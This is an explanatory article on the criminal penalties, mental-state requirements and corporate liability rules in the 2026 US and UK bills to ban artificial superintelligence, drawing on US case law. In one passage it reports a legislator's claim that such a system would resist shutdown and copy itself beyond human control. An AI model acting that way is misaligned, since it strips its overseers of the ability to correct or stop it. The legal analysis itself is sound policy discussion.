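# Criminal penalties and corporate officer liability in laws banning AI development

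## Criminal offences, mental states and who can be punished

Criminal penalties in laws banning AI development are the prison terms, fines and company-level sanctions for building a forbidden kind of AI system. Such laws mainly target artificial superintelligence, roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Lawmakers in two countries introduced bills of this kind in September 2026. In the United States, the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty" (forced dissolution, or loss of the authority to do business), according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would create new criminal offences, with possible penalties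 including large fines or imprisonment, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

Both bills would rely on general criminal law that long predates AI. That law determines what prosecutors must prove, how a crime differs from a civil violation, and when a company or its managers are liable for an employee's actions.

### The parts of an offence

A crime ordinarily consists of an outward act, which lawyers call the *actus reus*, and a guilty mind, which they call *mens rea* or scienter. Some scholars think the Latin maxim that joins the two is about a thousand years old, according to *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021).

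The outward part of a crime can include conduct, circumstances and results. The Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024), a guide for members of the US Congress, gives the example of a law against jaywalking at 2 p.m., where the jaywalking is the conduct and the hour is a circumstance. Some crimes also require a result, such as a death in homicide. In a ban on superintelligence, training or running the system would be the conduct, and the system's capabilities would be a circumstance.

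A result element, which requires proof that the conduct caused harm, would be of little use in such a ban because prosecutors would have to wait for the harm. Criminal law does not require one. Congress has made it a crime to produce, acquire or possess the smallpox virus without authority, whether or not anybody falls ill. If someone dies, the sentence rises to mandatory life imprisonment. Statutes can also punish a failure to act where the law imposes a duty, as when certain professionals commit a federal crime by not reporting child abuse. Attempt and conspiracy law covers people who set out to commit a crime but never complete it, and Sanders and Casar's summary covers anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban.

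The required mental state can differ from one element of an offence to the next. Federal law makes it a crime to assault a federal officer on duty, and in *United States v. Feola* (1975) the Supreme Court held that the attacker need not know the victim is an officer. The prosecution must still prove that the attacker intended the assault. This distinction could matter a great deal for a ban on AI development, because an engineer who knows she is training a model may not know that it has the forbidden capabilities.

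### Five mental states, from strict liability to willfulness

Federal statutes use dozens of words for mental states and define few of them, so a term's meaning often depends on the statute and the court. American lawyers therefore rely on the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute first produced in 1962. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the Code's terms with a glass at a crowded rooftop restaurant. The same glass can illustrate all five levels here, under an imaginary city ordinance that makes it a crime to let an object fall from a roof onto someone below.

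Under *strict liability*, a person can be convicted without proof of any mental state as to at least one element of the offence. For example, a patron would be guilty if she put her glass on a table well back from the edge and a freak gust carried it over and it hit a passer-by. Courts accept strict liability mainly for public welfare offences, which are regulatory crimes that typically concern dangerous goods such as explosives or toxic substances. People who handle such goods have reason to expect regulation because the goods are dangerous. Even then, the accused must generally know that she is dealing with something dangerous, though she need not know the facts that bring it within the statute.

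*Negligence* means failing to notice a substantial risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The patron is negligent if she rests her glass on the ledge and it never occurs to her that somebody might bump it. Foster observes that negligence is hardly a "mental" state, because the test is what the person should have noticed. Federal criminal statutes seldom use negligence.

*Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The patron is reckless if she sees people jostling along the ledge, realises that the glass may well fall, and leaves it there. Some statutes define the term more broadly, and courts disagree about whether knowing about the jostling is enough if she did not realise that the glass may well fall.

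*Knowledge* means awareness of the facts that make the conduct criminal, and usually does not require awareness of the law. A person who drops a glass onto a crowded pavement acts knowingly if she is practically certain that it will hit someone, even if she has no wish to hurt anybody. Federal courts also treat "willful blindness" as knowledge when a person believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

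*Willfulness*, in most US regulatory crimes, means acting with knowledge that the conduct is unlawful. A patron at a rooftop bar who reads a sign forbidding people to drop things off the roof, then drops a glass anyway, acts willfully even if she doesn't know which ordinance the sign refers to. A visitor who knows where his glass will land but honestly believes that local law allows him to drop it acts knowingly but not willfully. The Supreme Court has called "willfully" a word "of many meanings", so a legislature that doesn't define it risks having courts read it in a way the legislature didn't intend.

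The Model Penal Code has a further level, purpose, which covers the patron who throws the glass because she wants to hit a fan of the rival team. Purpose and willfulness can't be neatly ranked on one scale, because purpose concerns what a person wants and willfulness concerns what she knows about the law. For regulatory crimes, willfulness matters more than purpose, because the conduct is often something people do every day for ordinary reasons.

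The more culpable the mental state an offence requires, the more the prosecution must prove. Strict liability requires little more than proof that the prohibited act occurred and who was responsible for it. To prove willfulness, prosecutors also need evidence of what the defendant understood, which in a company usually means internal messages or a colleague willing to testify.

### Felonies, misdemeanors and civil penalties

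US federal law classifies crimes by the longest prison term the statute allows. A felony has a maximum of more than one year, a misdemeanor has a maximum of more than five days and up to one year, and an infraction has a maximum of five days or less. Felonies are divided into five classes, from E up to A, which covers crimes punishable by life imprisonment or death. The 20-year maximum in the Sanders and Casar summary would make the offence a Class C felony. Judges often sentence well below the maximum, using advisory guidelines as their starting point.

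The class also sets the maximum fine, unless the statute names another figure. For most felonies, the default maximum is $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. For the most serious misdemeanors, it is $100,000 and $200,000 respectively. A court may impose a higher fine, up to twice the gain from the crime or twice the loss it caused to others.

A civil penalty is money that a court or agency orders a violator to pay without convicting anyone of a crime. In most civil cases the government has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, while a criminal jury must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A civil penalty carries no prison term, and it carries less disgrace than a felony conviction. The difference in disgrace is smaller for minor regulatory crimes, for which the Supreme Court has said that conviction "does no grave damage to an offender's reputation".

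Criminal punishment is generally more drastic than civil penalties, as the Congressional Research Service notes, citing a standard treatise. But a civil penalty can be worse in a particular case. A company would much rather pay a criminal fine of $500,000 than a civil penalty of $5 billion. For individuals, criminal punishment is much more reliably the harsher of the two because they can face prison.

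### The employee, the company and the officer

The most direct approach is to punish the person who commits the act with the required mental state, such as the driver who dumps the waste or the engineer who starts the forbidden training run. In a large organisation this can fail because one person writes the code, another approves the budget and a third reads the test results, so there may be nobody who did the whole act while knowing all the relevant facts.

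The company itself can also be prosecuted. Under vicarious corporate liability, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Greenberg and Brotman, in *Strict Vicarious Criminal Liability for Corporations and Corporate Executives*, show that the benefit requirement gives companies little protection in practice. A driver who dumps hazardous waste meets it by saving his employer the cost of proper disposal, or just by intending to, even if the company ends up worse off. Federal appeals courts have upheld this form of liability even where the employee broke company policy or disobeyed an express instruction, and they do not accept a compliance programme, however extensive, as a defence.

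Courts usually trace the rule to *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909). The Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction after two of its managers agreed to pay rebates that brought the price of shipping sugar below the published rate. But the statute expressly treated an employee's act as the carrier's own. Greenberg and Brotman argue that the Court therefore decided only that Congress may impose such liability, and that later courts were wrong to read it into statutes that do not mention it. Their history seems sound, but it has not changed the prevailing rule in the appeals courts. The drafters of a ban can avoid the dispute by writing corporate liability into the text.

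Greenberg and Brotman, two lawyers, one of them a specialist in white-collar defence, want to abolish the doctrine. They object that it treats careful and careless companies alike, that a conviction hurts shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong, and that a single errant employee can bring down a multinational. The last objection is stronger when the law threatens companies with dissolution. Under the doctrine, one employee's unauthorised experiment could in principle expose the whole firm to that sentence, unless the statute also required some fault by senior management. A legislature could also adopt the lawyers' alternative to abolition, a defence for companies with a genuine compliance policy.

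The third route is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975). Under it, an officer who had authority to prevent or correct a violation can be convicted of it without having taken part. This is the most contested of the three routes because an officer can go to prison for a crime that other people committed.

### Why a ban would carry criminal penalties

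A legislature could rely on civil fines instead. The usual objection is that a company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. It compares the expected gain from a violation with the fine, discounted by the chance of getting caught, and breaks the law if the gain is larger. The default federal maximum fine for an organisation is $500,000, which a company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about every 13 minutes. Congress can write a much larger figure into a statute, or set the fine as a multiple of the gain. But the Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, a company cannot pay more than it has, and the money ultimately comes from shareholders, who may have had no say in the decision. A prison term falls on the people who made the decision, and the company cannot serve it for them. Whether executives change course under that threat is an empirical question.

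A second argument, more particular to AI, is that the harm could be irreversible. Civil liability works largely by making violators compensate their victims. Greenberg and Brotman rely on this when they argue that civil liability for the company, together with prosecution of the guilty employee, is a sufficient remedy for corporate crime. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence say there would be nothing left to remedy. In an article for PoliticsHome, the MP behind the UK bill wrote that nobody would control such a system once it existed, and that it would resist shutdown and replicate itself. Browne (2026), a former UK defence secretary writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, compared the danger with that of nuclear war and warned that humanity would get no second chance to avoid it. Many people doubt that forecast, but if it is right, damages would be useless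 as a remedy.

A prison sentence imposed after the event cannot undo irreversible harm either. Irreversibility is a reason to use criminal law only so far as the threat of punishment deters people beforehand, or the offence covers steps early enough for the police to intervene before the system is finished. It is at least as good a reason to use some civil tools, because a court can issue an order, or an inspector with the power to do so can halt a training run, sooner and on weaker evidence than a conviction needs. The drafters appear to accept this. Sanders and Casar would create a federal agency to monitor advanced systems throughout their lifecycle, and ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the United Kingdom, provides for "monitoring and control powers" alongside the prohibition. Criminal penalties would then give developers a reason to obey the inspectors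 and tell them the truth.

A legislature that wants such penalties must make four decisions. First, it must choose which mental state the prosecution has to prove. If the offence requires willfulness, a careless developer would go free, but strict liability could imprison a developer who had every reason to think her system was legal. Second, it must define the prohibited act so that developers can tell, before training a model, whether the model will be lawful. Third, it must decide how severe the offence should be, from a misdemeanor with a modest fine to a felony with decades in prison. Fourth, it must decide who can be punished, such as the engineer who ran the code, the company that employed her, or the executive who could have stopped her.

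## Penalty clauses in the 2026 bills to ban superintelligence

Both September 2026 bills would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly. They differ most on who could go to prison and what would happen to the company. According to press accounts, the US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would set prison terms for company decision-makers and for individuals working outside a company, and a company could lose its permission to operate. Under the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, anyone who commits the main offence could be imprisoned for life, whatever their rank, and companies would face large fines and lose their models.

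### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming", and the two lawmakers introduced the text, S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September. Their summary of the penalties predates the introduced text, which appears to be narrower.

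The sponsors also narrowed the definition of superintelligence between those dates. The summary had included systems that only match human performance. By 23 September the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the sponsors' second press release, which the Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

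The permanent ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would also ban less capable systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of the bill, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company. The ban would therefore extend beyond developers. An investor who pays for a training run could break it, and so could a researcher who keeps a copy of the finished model on a server.

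The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 computational operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

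Training a large model without permission would probably be the easiest of these violations to prove. Prosecutors could show the amount of computation from the data centre's records and the lack of a charter from the department's files. To convict somebody of building superintelligence, they would have to persuade a jury that a system outperforms humans across most domains.

The summary of 3 September applied the 20-year maximum to "any person" who broke the rules or tried to. Accounts of the introduced text are more qualified. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported a maximum of 20 years "in some cases". According to Tom's Guide, the fines and prison terms apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who violate the law recklessly. An executive might be reckless, for example, if her staff warned her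 that the next model could probably automate AI research and she approved the training run anyway.

The two wordings may differ in whether they cover employees. Suppose a chief executive approves a forbidden training run, an engineer at the company starts it, and an independent programmer starts another on rented computers. "Any person" covers all three, while the narrower wording covers the chief executive and the programmer but perhaps not the engineer. Prosecutors might still charge the engineer with aiding the chief executive's crime, since a general federal statute punishes accomplices as if they had committed the offence themselves. Her lawyers would reply that Congress chose to punish decision-makers and so meant to spare the people who work for them.

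Reason describes the company defendants as policymakers at "federally chartered AI companies". No company could hold a charter until the new department existed to issue one. Unless Congress made sure that the offence also covered executives of companies without charters, the criminal penalties might not apply to them during the initial pause, when the sponsors most want AI development to stop.

Under the summary, companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* takes to mean permanent closure. The sponsors used the phrase again on 23 September. But Tom's Guide reports that under the bill a company could lose its authorisation to operate and the government could seize intellectual property and assets associated with a violation, which sounds less final than permanent closure.

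If that authorisation is the charter for advanced AI, the effect of losing it would depend on what else the company sells. A company that earns nearly all its money from advanced models, such as OpenAI, would have little business left, while Google would lose its AI models but could still sell advertising. Revoking a charter would also be legally simpler than dissolving the company, because most American companies exist under state law, often Delaware's, while the federal government could withdraw the AI charter itself. Even without a conviction, the department could order the owner of a dangerous system to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

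Reason's main objection is that the bill would criminalise systems that already exist. In their press release of 23 September, the sponsors wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor characteristics. If the sponsors are right, the companies that own these models would violate the ban as soon as it took effect, simply by keeping them. A court would look at the evidence about each model rather than at a press release. But the objection is still a serious one for the penalty clauses, because a recklessness requirement would give little protection to an executive who knows from her company's test results what its models can do. Congress could deal with this by giving companies a fixed period to delete or modify existing models, with no penalty for those that comply.

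### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, drafted the UK bill. The draft existed by May 2026, and Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament that September, so the introduced text may differ from the draft in details such as clause numbers. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Its offences range in severity from poor record-keeping to building superintelligence.

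| Clause | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Developing superintelligence, or facilitating its development | Intent or recklessness | Individuals: life imprisonment. Companies: £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| 9 | Deploying or operating superintelligence | Intent | As for clause 7 |
| 14 | Pursuing a "precursor accelerant", such as automated AI research | Intent | As for clause 7 |
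| 19 | Giving false information, or destroying or hiding records | Intent to conceal | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| 30 | Disobeying inspectors, notices or emergency directions, or obstructing an inspector | Intent for obstruction; none stated for disobedience, but a reasonable excuse prevents liability | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| 13(9) | Failing to take precautions that the government prescribes for AI developers | None stated; a reasonable excuse prevents liability | A fine, at a level the government would set later |
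| 21 | Failing to meet monitoring duties, which fall mainly on suppliers of computing power | None stated; a reasonable excuse prevents liability | A civil penalty, with no stated maximum |

A single project at a London laboratory could lead to increasingly severe penalties. Suppose the government requires developers to filter hacking material out of their training data, and the laboratory fails to do so. It has committed the offence in clause 13(9) and faces a fine. The Home Secretary then issues a suspension notice ordering it to stop training, but the managers continue. They now face up to two years in prison under clause 30. If prosecutors can also show that the training carried a substantial risk of producing superintelligence, and that the managers recklessly disregarded that risk, the maximum becomes life. The failure to filter the data would count against them again, because under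 clause 8 it can be enough to prove recklessness unless the defence produces evidence to the contrary.

Any individual who commits one of the most serious offences can be sentenced to life in prison, and clause 22 extends liability to individuals who are partly responsible for someone else's offence. When sentencing, the judge must consider how much control the offender had, whether she held executive authority, what she did to reduce the risk and whether she cooperated with the authorities. A junior engineer could therefore be guilty of the same crime as her chief executive but receive a much shorter sentence. According to Tom's Guide, the US bill instead uses rank to limit who in a company prosecutors can charge.

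Clause 14 would allow a life sentence for intentionally pursuing automated AI research, even if the work never came close to producing superintelligence. The offence could take effect only after the Home Secretary specified automated research in regulations, which the bill requires her to do. The deployment offence in clause 9 requires intent, so a business that recklessly runs a superintelligent system built by somebody else would not commit it. To convict that business, prosecutors would have to argue that running the system also facilitated its development.

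The 10% limit is higher than the £18 million limit for any company with worldwide turnover above £180 million. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine is £2 billion. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about £2.7 million a day for the same company, which adds up to £1 billion over a year. The main formula matches the maximum civil penalty under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which allows the regulator Ofcom to fine internet companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue for failures such as not protecting users from illegal content. The superintelligence bill is much harsher than that Act because of its life sentence, daily fine and loss of property.

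A court that convicts an offender of developing, deploying or operating superintelligence must order the offender to forfeit everything relevant to the offence that went into the system or came out of it. This includes model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), datasets, source code, research records, computing hardware and all copies. The court must then order these destroyed, unless investigators need them as evidence. For a large developer, this could cost more than the fine, since a single data centre can be worth billions of pounds. AI companies also rent much of their computing power, and the draft has no exception for hardware that belongs to an innocent supplier. Read literally, it would require a judge to order a cloud company's chips destroyed because a customer had misused them.

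Several penalty clauses refer to the wrong provisions. Clause 20 sets the fine for "an offence under section 13(7)", but clause 13(7) only requires the Home Secretary to review her own risk assessment. The offence is in clause 13(9). Clause 18 attaches the life sentence to clause 14(1), although clause 14 has no subsections. The forfeiture rule applies to offences under clause 17(1) and (2), which set penalties but create no offences. Clauses 25 and 29 create offences without a penalty, and clause 30 creates nearly the same offences with a two-year maximum.

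Most of these mistakes probably wouldn't save a defendant. In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords held that judges may correct an obvious drafting error if they are sure what Parliament meant and what it would have enacted instead. Parliament clearly did not mean to fine the Home Secretary for a late review. But the Lords also said that criminal statutes may call for a stricter reading, and a company facing a fine of 10% of its turnover would have good reason to argue for one. Parliament could fix the mistakes with a few amendments.

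The draft Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, the final step in making a UK law. The government would have six months from Royal Assent to create immunity for whistleblowers and a self-reporting scheme, which is meant to stop people from hiding accidental results because they fear prosecution. For up to three months, a researcher who discovered a dangerous capability by accident could therefore face a life sentence without either protection. Delaying the offences until both protections exist would fix this, but development would stay legal for longer.

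The offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom. An executive in California who directs a team in London could be guilty, because the draft treats anyone who directs or controls work in the country as engaging in it there. But she would commit no offence by training the same model entirely in Texas. The bill could therefore have little effect on companies that keep their training and research abroad, although any fine would be based on their worldwide turnover.

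### AI laws that rely on money

Other American AI legislation relies on financial penalties. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the US Senate as S. 2938, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than 2% of its revenue. The fine could be set above that minimum, and a company that refused to comply for months could owe far more.

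California and New York have set maximum penalties instead. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of revenue for the same company. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

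These sums are much smaller than the penalties in the two superintelligence bills, but the laws that set them cover much less serious conduct. A company that misses the deadline for an incident report has not built anything the state forbids, and it can correct the violation by filing the report. A daily fine similarly gives a company that is refusing an evaluation a reason to comply sooner. The UK bill also punishes its least serious violations more lightly, so a computing supplier that keeps poor records faces only a civil penalty.

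### Prospects in Congress and Parliament

S. 5493 has little chance of passing in its present form. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide later reported that it was still in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it. The sponsors said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won back both chambers in the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Even then, the bill would need either a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto or the signature of President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

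Published objections have mostly concerned the ban itself rather than the punishments. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a 2026 ITIF statement because it would give up medical, scientific and economic benefits. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill even though their own managers could face prison under it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

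Casar has since proposed a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. In an interview released on 11 November 2026, he said the bill would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Reason connects the proposal with an estimate that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published a few days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

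Casar answered a question about the mechanics of this narrower ban by referring the interviewer to S. 5493. That bill is little help, since it brings up recursive self-improvement a single time and leaves the term undefined, as Reason notes. A short bill would need its own definition, and it would have to specify the required mental state, who could be prosecuted and the maximum sentence. Clause 14 of the UK draft is the closest existing model. It punishes only intentional work, and it covers research that AI systems carry out without human approval at each important stage. The Republicans whom Casar hopes to win over would probably resist its life sentence.

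Sobel's bill is also unlikely to become law. He introduced it as an individual MP rather than on behalf of the government, and few such bills pass unless ministers support them or at least give them parliamentary time. MPs often use them to raise an idea in Parliament that they hope the government will adopt later. If ministers did adopt this bill, government lawyers would almost certainly redraft the penalty clauses.

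## Choosing the mental state the prosecution must prove

A legislature that makes it a crime to build superintelligence can write the required mental state into the statute or leave it to the courts. When a statute doesn't specify a mental state, American courts rarely impose strict liability for a serious crime. For a ban on AI development, they would probably require knowledge, which few developers have before they train a model. Sanders and Casar appear to have chosen recklessness instead. ControlAI's UK draft also uses recklessness, but defines it broadly enough to cover some people who would be merely negligent under American law.

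### How US courts fill a silence

In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to assume that Congress had removed the need for a guilty mind just because the statute didn't mention an intent to steal. Joseph Morissette had taken rusting practice-bomb casings from a military bombing range and sold three tons of them for $84. Prosecutors charged him with knowingly converting government property. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned the casings, but the trial judge refused to let the jury consider that defence. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he was guilty only if he knew the facts that made the taking wrongful.

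The Court applied the same presumption to a more dangerous object in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Harold Staples owned a rifle that somebody had modified to fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under federal law. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison, and the statute named no mental state. Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically in his hands. The justices held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun. They reasoned that millions of Americans own guns lawfully, so owning one does not by itself give a person reason to think she may be committing a crime. They also took the ten-year sentence as a sign that Congress had not meant to punish people who didn't know the facts.

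Congress fairly often leaves the required mental state open. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Without Intent Revisited*, researchers from a conservative think tank and a defence lawyers' association studied 446 offences proposed in the Congress of 2005 and 2006, and judged that 57% lacked an adequate mental-state requirement. Both organisations campaign for stronger requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea Reform* (2016) analysed several bills that would have written a default mental state into federal law, but none passed, so courts still work from the presumption.

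Even when Congress names a mental state, judges must decide which elements of the offence it covers. *Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned two doctors convicted of prescribing opioids unlawfully. Federal law forbids "knowingly or intentionally" distributing controlled drugs except as authorised. The government argued for an objective standard because, as SCOTUSblog reported, it thought physicians should not be able to decide for themselves that any manner or volume of distribution counts as medicine. Justice Breyer, writing for six justices of the Supreme Court, ruled for the doctors, holding that once a doctor produces some evidence of authority to prescribe, the government must prove that she knew or intended that her prescriptions exceeded it.

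The licensing part of an AI ban could have the same structure, since training a large model would be a crime unless the company held a charter that covered it. If Congress used the words in the drug statute, an executive who sincerely believed that the company's charter covered the training run would have a defence, even if her belief was unreasonable. Breyer noted, however, that the less reasonable a belief is, the less likely a jury is to accept that the defendant held it.

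### The exception for dangerous goods

If Congress passed a ban without specifying a mental state, prosecutors would rely on the public welfare cases. In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), a company shipped sulphuric acid without describing it properly on the shipping papers. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" the shipping regulations, and the trial judge dismissed the charge because prosecutors had not alleged that the company knew of the regulation. The Supreme Court reinstated the charge, reasoning that people who handle dangerous acid should expect the government to regulate it, so the company only had to know what it was shipping. But the justices added that a shipper who honestly thought it was sending distilled water would not be guilty.

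An AI company could hardly claim to be surprised that the government regulates the training of its largest models. But a chief executive who doesn't know that her model can automate AI research is much like the shipper who thinks the drum contains water. She could also cite *Staples*, because many companies train AI models lawfully and the maximum sentence under the Sanders and Casar bill is twice the one in that case. A court would therefore probably require proof that she knew what the model could do, though it might require only recklessness. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that negligence was not enough under a threats statute that specified no mental state, but it did not decide whether recklessness was.

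The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, compared the bill's 20-year sentence with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons but named no mental state. If the introduced bill punishes people who "recklessly violate the law", as Tom's Guide words it, a court would have to decide whether the executive must be reckless about the model's abilities or about the law. *International Minerals* supports the first reading, because the justices interpreted "knowingly violates" as requiring knowledge of the facts.

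### What "willfully" adds

Sillasse Bryan used other people to buy pistols in Ohio, filed off the serial numbers and resold the guns on street corners in Brooklyn. He had no dealer's licence, and a federal statute punished people who willfully dealt in guns without one. Bryan argued that prosecutors had not shown he knew about the licensing law. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that they needed to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful. Filing off the serial numbers was strong evidence that he did.

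Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it had to report any cash transaction above $10,000, so he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for slightly less than that. Federal law made it a crime to willfully split up transactions to avoid such reports. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that prosecutors had to prove he knew the splitting itself was illegal, and it ruled for him because they had not. Congress removed the willfulness requirement from that offence later the same year.

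The Supreme Court explained in *Bryan* that cash-reporting rules like those in *Ratzlaf* are technical enough to catch people whose conduct seems innocent, but that Bryan's street gun dealing did not raise this concern. A ban on AI development could produce both kinds of case. An executive who secretly trains a forbidden model and deletes the logs resembles Bryan, as do many defendants in chip-smuggling cases, where prosecutors must also prove willfulness. An executive who openly trains a model after misreading a rule about how to count computing operations is closer to Ratzlaf, and a court might require proof that she knew of the rule.

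### Willful blindness

Willful blindness counts as knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the test for it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case, borrowing the rule from criminal law. A Hong Kong company had bought a rival's deep fryer, copied nearly everything except its outward appearance, and then hired a lawyer to search for conflicting patents without telling him about the copying. The Court required proof that the company believed there was a high probability of a patent and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

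An AI executive would meet that test if her staff told her that a model could almost certainly automate AI research, and she cancelled the evaluation so that no document would confirm it. She probably wouldn't meet it if she never asked, because the rule requires a deliberate step. She also wouldn't meet it if she thought the capability was possible but unlikely. The justices distinguished willful blindness from recklessness, which requires awareness of a substantial risk rather than a high probability. A developer unsure what her next model will be able to do could therefore be guilty under a recklessness standard but not under willful blindness.

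### Executive Order 14294

President Trump signed Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, on 9 May 2025 to discourage criminal prosecution under federal regulations, especially for strict-liability offences. The order describes these offences as "generally disfavored", a phrase from a 1978 Supreme Court decision, and asks agencies to consider civil penalties for them instead. It directs prosecutors to focus on people who allegedly knew that their conduct was unlawful, a policy close to a willfulness requirement. Under the order, new rules with criminal penalties should state a mental state for every element, and agencies must submit any proposed strict-liability crime to the White House's regulatory review office.

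The order gave agencies 45 days to publish guidance on when they would refer violations to the Department of Justice. Under the order, agencies should weigh the harm, the violator's potential gain, any specialised knowledge, and evidence that the violator knew the conduct was unlawful. Several agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Labor, issued guidance in mid-2025 that largely repeats these factors. The order also gave agencies a year to list every regulatory crime they enforce, with its penalties and required mental state, and strongly discouraged prosecuting any crime not listed.

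Lawyers disagreed about how much the order would change. Beveridge & Diamond's *What the New Executive Order on “Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations” Means* predicted fewer but more severe environmental prosecutions, focused on egregious, intentional misconduct. Latham & Watkins (2025) thought the practical effects might be limited. Agencies do not have to publish the cases they decline to refer, so outsiders cannot easily measure the order's effect on prosecutions.

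The order would give AI executives little protection from a ban. It concerns violations of regulations, while Congress would create the main offence by statute. It could apply to detailed rules that a Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote later, but it exempts laws and regulations related to national security. A government that banned superintelligence would probably treat those rules as exempt. Even where the order applied, three of its four referral factors would often count against an AI executive, because the executive has expert knowledge, stands to gain a great deal and may have created a serious risk.

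### One training run at every level

Suppose Congress forbids training a model that can automate AI research. A company's forecasting team tells the chief executive that the next model has a 15% chance of gaining that ability. She reads the forecast and approves the training run, and three months later tests show that the model has the ability. The table gives the likely result if prosecutors charge her with training the model.

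| Mental state | Likely result | Evidence that decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Guilty | The test results and the record of her approval |
| Negligence | Very probably guilty | Expert testimony on what a careful developer would have done |
| Recklessness | Probably guilty | The forecast, proof that she read it, and how she responded |
| Knowledge | Not guilty | The forecast, which now helps the defence |
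| Willfulness | Not guilty | The forecast and any legal advice she received |

Under strict liability, the chief executive would be just as guilty if her team had forecast a one-in-a-million chance. Her lawyers could still dispute the test results, perhaps by arguing that the model speeds up research but cannot automate it, and they could use a low forecast to ask for a shorter sentence.

Negligence covers people who should have noticed a risk, and someone who noticed it and went ahead is at least as much to blame. The Model Penal Code therefore treats proof of recklessness or knowledge as sufficient for an offence of negligence. An officer charged with negligence might call researchers from rival companies to testify that they approve training runs with similar forecasts. This would help her but might not be enough, because a whole industry can be careless.

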